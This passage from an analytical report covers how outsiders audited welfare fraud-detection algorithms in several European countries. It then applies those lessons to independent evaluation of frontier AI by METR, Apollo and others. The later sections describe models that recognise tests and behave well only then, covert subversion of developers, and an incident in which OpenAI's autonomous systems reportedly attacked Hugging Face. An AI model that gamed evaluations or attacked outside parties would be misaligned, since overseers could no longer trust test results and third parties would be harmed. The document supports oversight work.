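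The Algemene Rekenkamer points out that the tax authority needs more staff to check applications without a model. This is a drawback if the model finds incorrect claims better than random selection does.

### How often internal review fails

These cases cannot show how often internal review fails, because they became public only after someone investigated, sued or published an assessment. Outsiders may never hear about a biased model that reviewers rejected before anyone used it, so the known cases could make internal review look worse than it is. They could also make it look better, because they leave out failures that nobody has discovered.

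A later Court of Audit study found that the Dutch government was using or had tested 433 AI systems, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The government had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5%, or about 22, appeared in the official register of algorithms. The count does not show how many of the systems score people for investigation. At three a year, auditors would need 40 years to examine the 120 systems then in regular use.

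The six failures among nine algorithms do not provide a general failure rate either, because the auditors chose algorithms they considered risky. They warn against drawing general conclusions. Even if they had chosen at random, six failures out of nine would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 30% to 93%. They initially selected the childcare benefits model too, but left it out because it was no longer in use. An audit limited to current systems will therefore miss some of the worst failures.

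Less is known about local government. The consultancy magazine Compact reports that after the warning about Rotterdam's model, the interior minister, Hanke Bruins Slot, declined to commission a national investigation of municipal algorithms, partly because municipalities were responsible for investigating their own. To estimate how often internal review fails, investigators would need to pick systems at random from a complete list that includes abandoned ones, and compare how each system treated different groups. In 2024 the Dutch register was far too incomplete for this.

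## What outsiders could find with each kind of access

No outsider in these cases got everything needed for a full audit of a welfare fraud model. What they could find depended on whether they had the model, the results of investigations, or only a statement from someone who had seen more.

| Case | What outsiders got | What they could establish | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
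| Rotterdam | Code, model file and training records, without outcomes | Which traits raised a score, alone and combined | Whether the model was wrong more often about some groups |
| Sweden | Outcomes of model-prompted and random checks, without the model | Which groups the model wrongly selected more often | Which inputs caused the differences |
| Amsterdam | Code, documents and the results of tests the city ran for them | Referral and error rates by group | Whether the city's counts were right |
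| Dutch student grants | The formula, and totals linked to students' origin | How far the score and officials' choices each added to the disparity | Why officials chose as they did |
| France | Code and weights of the model in use | The score of any household they could describe | Which real households score high, and which are wrongly checked |
| United Kingdom | A monitoring body's confidential visit | That the monitoring body was satisfied nationality was not an input | Whether its conclusion was right |

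Outsiders with access to the model can test how it selects people. In Rotterdam, journalists could change a person's recorded sex, leave everything else alone and see the score change. Outcome data let outsiders see who is wrongly selected. In Sweden, journalists could use these data to show that the model selected honest women more often than honest men, but they could not have told the agency which input to remove. A full audit needs the model and the outcomes for the same people, a record of each person's demographic group, and some random checks.

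A narrower finding can require much less access. The Dutch data protection authority needed only the scorecards to find that the childcare benefits model discriminated.

### When the agency runs the tests

Amsterdam came closest to allowing a full audit. Lighthouse Reports asked for code, documents and data in January 2023, and the city immediately complied. European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists designed tests and the city ran them. The city returned counts of correct and incorrect flags, broken down by eight characteristics such as gender, citizenship and parenthood. The counts covered the training data, the first trial and the live pilot, before and after the city adjusted the model.

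The journalists had to trust these counts. They acknowledge that the city could have given them wrong or even invented numbers, though they saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched the city's unpublished reports. They were more worried that the city could not fully reproduce its own work, including the original split between the records used to train the model and those used to test it. This matters because testing a model on records it was trained on makes it look better than it is. Some results for the adjusted model also differed from the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were similar.

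Lighthouse Reports suggests this kind of remote access could become a template for auditing public algorithms. It would work better if a third party held the data and ran the tests, as Statistics Netherlands did for student grants. Agencies would also need to save the exact data and code used to produce each published result.

The British monitoring body probably saw more than most journalists will, but outsiders can't check its conclusion. Confidential access can still be useful if the people given access are allowed to publish their tests and results.

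### Denmark: four models out of as many as sixty

Udbetaling Danmark pays pensions, child benefits, maternity benefits and other support. It links public registers covering residence, citizenship, family, housing and income, and its models use the data to list people to investigate. It reportedly had up to 60 models in 2019. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes an attempt to find out whether the models discriminated.

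In January 2024 Amnesty asked the agency's data scientists to collaborate on an audit, and the agency refused on 2 February. On 25 March Amnesty filed a freedom of information request for documents on the models' design and for statistics on whom they rated as high risk, by demographic group. A month later it received documents on four models, with many of the inputs redacted.

The agency said the data were too sensitive to share and that details of the models would help fraudsters. It also said that it did not hold the demographic data and that it kept overwriting its records of high-risk cases, so no earlier records survived. When Amnesty asked for the agency's own tests of the models, the agency said it had not kept them.

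These answers are hard to reconcile with what officials had told Amnesty in an interview that January. They said they tried to keep the true positive rate, the share of incorrect claims that a model finds, roughly equal across groups. To calculate that rate, they would have needed to know each person's group and estimate how many incorrect claims the model had missed. The agency also links registers that record citizenship and place of birth. Its answers may have meant only that it did not store this information alongside the risk scores.

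Amnesty rightly objects that requiring equal true positive rates across groups is too weak a test, because it ignores people who are wrongly selected. A model could find half of the incorrect claims in each of two groups while wrongly referring 5% of honest people in one and 15% in the other.

Without referral rates, Amnesty had to infer the models' effects from their design. A model called "Really Single" looks for people who receive extra money as single pensioners or parents but may live with a partner. It searches for households that differ from most others, and its most influential inputs include scores for housing and unusual residence. One official gave the example of 20 adults registered in a two-room flat.

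Amnesty argues that this could target migrants, who more often live in large families. It cites a 2022 study in which 3% of older people from the Danish majority lived in extended families, compared with 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. This is plausible, but the documents do not show how the model scores extended families. Amnesty says the model could also pick out someone living alone in a large home.

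The evidence is stronger for "Model Abroad", which helps find people who have moved away and kept their benefits. It measures a person's ties to other countries partly by their citizenship. The documents show that the agency focused its search on people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty calls this direct discrimination, and the design itself supports the claim, as with the Dutch scorecards.

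According to Amnesty International UK, the agency replied that using citizenship does not count as processing sensitive personal information. That reply addresses data protection but does not explain why foreign citizens should face more checks. More relevantly, an official argued that pensioners with foreign citizenship have more reason to move back to their home country. Amnesty could not assess this defence without figures that the agency did not release.

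Amnesty did obtain some overall results. In 2023, 54% of the cases that investigators opened because of "Really Single" were legitimate. For "Model Abroad", 90% of cases were not fraudulent, according to Fortune (2024). These figures show the share of investigations that found nothing, but not whether the models did better than chance or whom they wrongly selected. For example, if only one recipient in 200 had secretly moved abroad, a model would be 20 times better than random selection if one in ten of the people it selected had done so.

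Danish authorities rejected specific findings in Amnesty's report. The report's evidence supports a claim of unequal treatment in the design of "Model Abroad", but for the other models it shows only a risk of discrimination. Amnesty itself mostly writes of risk. It accepts that deleting demographic data protects privacy, but says the agency should keep group totals so that someone can test for bias.

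### Would fraudsters use the information?

The argument about evasion is strongest when people can choose what they tell the agency. A gang that applies for benefit advances under invented identities could pick an age and household that the model scores as low risk. People can also easily change inputs such as how often they log in to a website, which an older French model used. But a real parent cannot change their children's ages, and few people would give up a benefit to lower their risk score.

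There is little evidence on what happens after disclosure. The criteria for checking Dutch students were public for more than a decade. A dishonest student could have used them to avoid a check by registering at a friend's address far from their parents. Living close to parents was linked to misuse in the 2014 random sample but not in the 2017 one. Evasion could produce that pattern, but so could chance or differences between the samples.

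In France, CNAF published its new model's code and weights while using it, which suggests that it considered the risk acceptable. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the model's results before and after the release. CNAF could do this by measuring the model's lift over random checks in both periods.

We can't tell from Rotterdam's disclosure whether revealing a model helps people evade detection, because the city had already stopped using the model. Even if revealing a model's inputs does help them, that is a poor reason to withhold its results by group. Britain's DWP published such results and kept using its model.

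Secrecy can also hurt an agency that has a good answer to its critics. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes how Foxglove and a disabled people's group spent three years investigating a DWP algorithm that they suspected of targeting disabled claimants. They learned that caseworkers received a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases and did not see the scores. They concluded that, as far as they could tell, the algorithm was not leading to unfair investigations of disabled people, and ended the case.

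That conclusion may be too generous. Hiding the score can keep it from influencing a caseworker's judgement, but if the mix contains more high-scoring cases than a random draw would, the score still affects who gets reviewed. As Foxglove says, DWP could have published this description at the start. Outsiders could then have asked how it chose the mix of cases.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Privacy is a good reason to withhold individual records. Someone who knew a neighbour's age, district, children and past relationships might have recognised that neighbour in Rotterdam's training data, even without names.

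The same concern does not justify withholding a model's rules or totals for large groups. Withholding results for very small groups, as Statistics Netherlands did, protects individuals, but it may also prevent an auditor from seeing results for groups defined by several traits, such as migrant mothers in one district. Running tests inside a secure system could cover more of these groups without releasing the records.

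The argument for trade secrecy is strongest when a company sells the same software to many governments. If one government published the code, competitors could copy it, and the company might refuse to bid for public contracts. In Denmark, the contractor NNIT cited confidentiality when it declined to give Amnesty details of its contract, according to GIJN's *How We Did It*.

Agencies stretch the argument when they apply it to test results, because a competitor could not rebuild the software from a table of error rates. Feathers describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, obtained contracts that required Pondera to deliver validation tests for its fraud-detection software. When the group asked for the results, agencies stalled or called them proprietary. Rotterdam also released the code of a model that Accenture had helped to develop, so a contractor's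 involvement need not prevent disclosure.

According to the Spanish legal article *La información sobre la lógica aplicada en el credit scoring automatizado*, the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that companies cannot use trade secrecy to refuse people an explanation of their automated credit scores. The ruling helps a person who has been scored, but not a researcher who wants to compare thousands of people.

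### Freedom of information and the BOSCO ruling

Much of what outsiders learned came from freedom of information requests, but the results depended heavily on whom they asked. Amsterdam complied at once, while Rotterdam released its model file only after a year of negotiation. Requests are also of little use when an agency never compared groups or, as in Denmark, overwrote its records.

Spain's Supreme Court strengthened the argument for access in September 2025, in a case about BOSCO, a program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2026) explains that the transparency group Civio asked the government for the source code in 2018 so that it could check reports of wrongful refusals. In 2019, Spain's transparency council granted access to technical documents and test results but not the code, and two courts then ruled against Civio.

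The Spanish government opposed releasing the source code partly on security grounds. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), a government report warned that outsiders who knew the code could attack official systems, mine cryptocurrency on them and reach the tax agency's data. These claims reflect a reasonable concern, since attackers can search published code for flaws.

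According to Civio (2025), the Supreme Court replied that officials can generally foresee such risks and design the software to withstand them. The judges added that outside scrutiny can reveal weaknesses for officials to fix, which Civio says happened with Spain's Covid contact-tracing app. They also found that the government had not explained how disclosure would harm its intellectual property. Intellectual property protection was weaker in this case because the state owned BOSCO and did not sell it.

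The BOSCO judgment is a strong precedent, but judges must still weigh specific risks in each case. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) overstates its reach by saying that it requires transparency for any public algorithm that affects people's rights. The court also gave weight to the fact that BOSCO made decisions automatically and without giving reasons. An agency with a fraud model could argue that its officials make the decisions and that disclosure would help people evade checks. It would have to show a concrete risk, though, because the court rejected general appeals to secrecy.

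The ruling may also be less useful for machine learning systems. BOSCO's code contains the rules that decide a claim, but the code used to train a model may not contain what the model learned, which is why journalists in Rotterdam needed the model file as well. Future requests should ask for both the training code and the model file. Vink (2026) reports in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio is preparing requests based on the judgment, and that its targets include social security and employment services.

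### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. Amnesty argues that fraud models belong at least in this category. An agency might answer that choosing whom to check is different from judging eligibility. The handmade formula used for Dutch student grants discriminated, but a formula like that may not count as AI under the Act.

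The main duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Permission to use sensitive data to test for bias | In force since summer 2026 |
| Impact assessment for new high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
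| Registration of new high-risk systems | In practice, 2 December 2027 |
| Compliance for public authorities' existing systems | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |

The registration date is an inference. The postponement does not cover the registration article, but the duty to register depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which start to apply in December 2027.

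In the impact assessment, a public authority must consider a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The new law lets the authority reuse parts of its data protection assessment to avoid duplicate work. But if the authority never compared groups in the data protection assessment, it could repeat the omission in the impact assessment.

Registration will help outsiders learn that a system exists, so they know what to ask for. A provider that decides its system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it, though with fewer details than the original Act required. National authorities can ask for the reasoning behind that decision, but the public has no right to do so.

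Public bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can also request documents that the Act requires. They must go through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, which must get the documents from the agency or developer if necessary. Sweden's Equality Ombudsman, for example, could request documents without waiting for a complaint. Journalists and claimants cannot use this power, and it will reveal little about benefit models until agencies have to produce the documents.

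The rule on sensitive data removes one obstacle to testing by letting agencies use information such as ethnic origin to look for bias if other data would not be enough. They must keep the data under strict security and delete it afterwards. But the law expressly creates no duty for an agency that only uses a model to run such a test. It also bars other parties from accessing the sensitive data, so an agency relying on this rule could not give the records to an outside auditor, though it could still publish group totals that identify nobody.

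The ban on social scoring has no grace period for existing systems. Amnesty argues that the ban covers Denmark's models, because they judge people using data collected for other purposes and lead to unfavourable treatment. Udbetaling Danmark says its checks are proportionate, have a clear purpose and are not social scoring. If the agency is right, it could keep using its models until August 2030 without an impact assessment under the Act, as long as it did not significantly change their design.

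## What carries over to more capable AI systems

Outsiders gained access to most of the welfare models through information requests, lawsuits or a city's mistake. In autumn 2026 two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, began inviting outside evaluators to examine their models. These include general-purpose models, which can handle questions on almost any subject, and agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by using software. The evaluators can see much that no journalist saw in Rotterdam or Stockholm, but the companies choose them and can redact what they write. Two other lessons from the welfare audits, about base rates and about testing the system people actually use, also apply to these models, though less closely.

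### From querying a model to working inside the company

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors cannot assess an AI system properly just by querying it. With this "black-box" access, an auditor chooses the inputs and sees the outputs. "White-box" access also lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings. "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results. As far as the public knew in January 2024, companies had given outside auditors of their leading models only black-box access and a few documents.

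There are so many possible inputs that an auditor has to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a rare failure. An auditor who can only send queries cannot study a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues, more mildly, that black-box access should be the minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. Sweden is an exception to both arguments. Journalists there never queried the parental-benefit model, but the outcome data gave them strong evidence that it treated women unfairly. Those data existed because each investigation had recorded whether the claim was wrong, whereas few uses of a chatbot leave a comparable record.

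### What Anthropic lets METR see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that the team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

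Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and shows how much redactions can matter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October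 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, a much broader right than the one it announced in October. The difference may be because METR started the work two months before that announcement.

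Readers therefore have to take much of the estimate on trust, as they do the conclusion of the British monitoring body that was satisfied after a confidential visit to DWP. But METR published a range, listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said how far its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also stronger than most of the reasons welfare agencies gave. It wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers, which evidence about what makes AI research faster could plausibly do. A welfare agency can publish its referral rates without revealing its model, but an AI company's evidence about risk may itself be a trade secret.

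An earlier assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, left less out. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### OpenAI's four assessors

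Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower. The table draws on that announcement, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and statements by two of the assessors: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

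| Assessor | Task | Access | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for six people over four months | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | The first phase covers only that run |
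| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts, for six weeks | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Model internals | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and alignment tests look for behaviour such as deception.

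OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask for redactions of confidential information, though in Apollo's case it cannot do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but for other findings it could mean that the public hears of a problem only after the company has declared it solved.

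The assessors have some protection too. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can say so. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Critics told NPR that this falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.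 Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The rule that assessors can speak only to approved employees may prove the most harmful. The Dutch data protection regulator had to visit the office and question staff to find out that the tax authority's written answers were false. Under this rule, an assessor is less likely to hear that an official answer is wrong.

### Invited and uninvited outsiders

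The regulator did not need the tax authority's permission, but evaluators at AI companies can do similar work only while the company agrees, and the company picks them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, even though both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work.

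Being invited to evaluate a system has advantages, though. Journalists investigating Rotterdam spent nearly two years getting material on a model the city had already stopped using. Amsterdam cooperated willingly and gave journalists results from every stage of its project. An evaluator inside an AI company can likewise examine a model during training, when the developers can still change it.

Good access also doesn't guarantee influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little effect on companies' decisions. Sweden's inspectorate had the outcome data and reached a clear conclusion in 2018, but the agency kept using its model for another seven years.

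There is also no settled system for funding independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture, which helped Rotterdam develop its fraud model, also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in those businesses trusting the technology.

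### When the harm is one in 10,000

AI companies often look for things far rarer than an incorrect benefit claim. Suppose one chatbot conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a company runs a detector over a million conversations. The detector catches 99% of the harmful ones (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
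| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The detector raises about 10,100 alarms, of which 99 are correct, a precision of just under 1%. If the company had tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless conversations, it would have expected 99 correct alarms and one false one, a precision of 99%. Amsterdam's test data overstated precision in the same way, but by much less.

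The detector is still useful. A flagged conversation is 98 times as likely to be harmful as one chosen at random, a far larger increase than Rotterdam's base rate would allow. If a second detector with the same error rates checked every alarm, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, about 98 correct alarms and 100 false ones would remain. But detectors that learned from similar examples would probably share many mistakes.

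For half of its flags to be correct without a second check, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%. The company would have to test it on about 30,000 harmless conversations to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.01%, even if the detector flagged none of them.

Rare events also make it easy to hide a difference between groups. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 0.8% of harmless conversations in one language and 2.4% in another, with harm equally common in both. Speakers of the second language face false alarms three times as often, but the false discovery rates, 98.8% and 99.6%, look almost the same. How much this matters depends on what follows an alarm. An employee who reads a harmless conversation intrudes on someone's privacy, and a person whose account is suspended could lose their work.

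Random checks, the best remedy in the welfare cases, take much more work when harm is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, more than a third of random samples of 10,000 would contain no harmful conversations. A company could have another AI model read everything, but that model's mistakes would distort the count. The company could also insert known harmful examples and see how many the detector catches. This measures the detector's sensitivity with little effort, but only for harms that somebody thought to write down.

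Missing answers can also be mistaken for good news when evaluating AI. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative when summarising a staff survey. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion, citing METR's own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The tests are the better reason, because a lack of reports is weak evidence unless someone would have noticed the automation and been free to publish it.

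### Testing the version that people use

A benefit agency's model gives the same record the same score whoever runs it, but a chatbot's answer can depend on how the question reaches it. For example, an auditor might find a third of a chatbot's answers about voting rules wrong after asking through the developer interface, which other companies use to build products on the model.

The developer could object that some of its app's safeguards were inactive there. That objection would be sound in principle, because a voter who consults the chatbot directly will normally use the app, but it would not show that the safeguards improve these answers. Separate figures for both routes, with the same questions asked on the same days, would show whether they do, given enough answers. With 100 answers from each route, a difference between error rates of 33% and 23% could easily be due to chance.

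The public can also reach the model through the developer interface. For example, a voter might ask a question in another company's app that runs on the same model, with whatever safeguards that company has added. Errors there affect people too, but they are evidence about a different product. The same distinction mattered at DUO, where testing only the 2019 risk scores would have missed the bias in whom officials visited.

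### Models that recognise a test

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, one advantage of querying a system is that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice. This guarantee holds only if the auditor queries the same set-up that the public uses. It also fails if the model can detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

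Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. It also reports that Apollo's joint research with OpenAI demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. In 2024, Casper and colleagues worried about developers adjusting a model's answers to known tests, but a model that recognises a test can also change its behaviour without anyone at the company intending it.

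A rough calculation shows how much weaker test results can become when a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about one in 1,000 tasks of the same kind. Suppose the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 tests then provide evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the limit rises to about one in 100. The evaluator usually does not know what share of the tests the model recognises, so cannot correct for it.

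Apollo gives two other reasons. A model can cause serious harm long before release, while only the company's staff are using it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures for the model, such as whether it monitors every use and how it responds to a warning. As an example, Apollo cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says tests of the final model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

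The obvious response is to examine records of real use alongside test results, as Amsterdam did when it checked its pilot for bias. OpenAI's assessors will do some of this. Apollo will look for attempts at subversion during internal use, and METR will sample records from training. But Transluce cannot publish what it finds about models used only internally, and Apollo thinks tests before release come too late for those models.

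### Where the analogy fails

A welfare fraud model turns a record into a number, which the agency uses for one decision. Journalists could therefore test Rotterdam's model by changing one fact about each person. The method still works when someone uses a general-purpose model for a single decision, such as ranking job applicants, but it works less well for an agent that spends hours on a task. Changing a name at the start could alter hundreds of later steps, and two runs with identical instructions may differ anyway. An evaluator would need many runs to separate the effect of the name from chance, and a rule for deciding which differences made the result worse.

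Frontier models also change faster than auditors can report on them, whereas Rotterdam retrained its model once a year and DUO kept the same formula for over a decade. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November but covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, almost four months earlier. If METR's central estimate of the company's pace is right, in that time Anthropic made about as much progress as it used to make in seven months. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a warning is much less useful if it arrives after the next model.

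The largest difference is in the record of outcomes. An investigation of a benefit claim ended in a finding that someone could count, even though investigators could be biased and the definition of fraud was open to dispute. Some AI tasks also have countable outcomes. For example, an answer about a polling deadline is either right or wrong. For other questions, nobody has agreed what to count. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain what it meant.

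The arithmetic of the welfare audits applies to AI failures that are frequent enough to count, such as wrong answers, false alarms and unequal refusals. A control sample can show how many benefit claims are incorrect because thousands of them are. The gravest AI risks are catastrophes that have never happened, so they have no base rate for a sample to measure, and precision and lift are meaningless for them.

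In Apollo's approach, evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Its pilot at OpenAI covers four, including that training did not reward subversion and that strong tests do not elicit it. Evaluators can check such claims without waiting for a disaster, but someone still has to decide what would count as failure. The fairness test that Sweden's agency wrote for itself was hard to fail. Similarly, tests for subversion may find none because they were weak or because the model recognised them.
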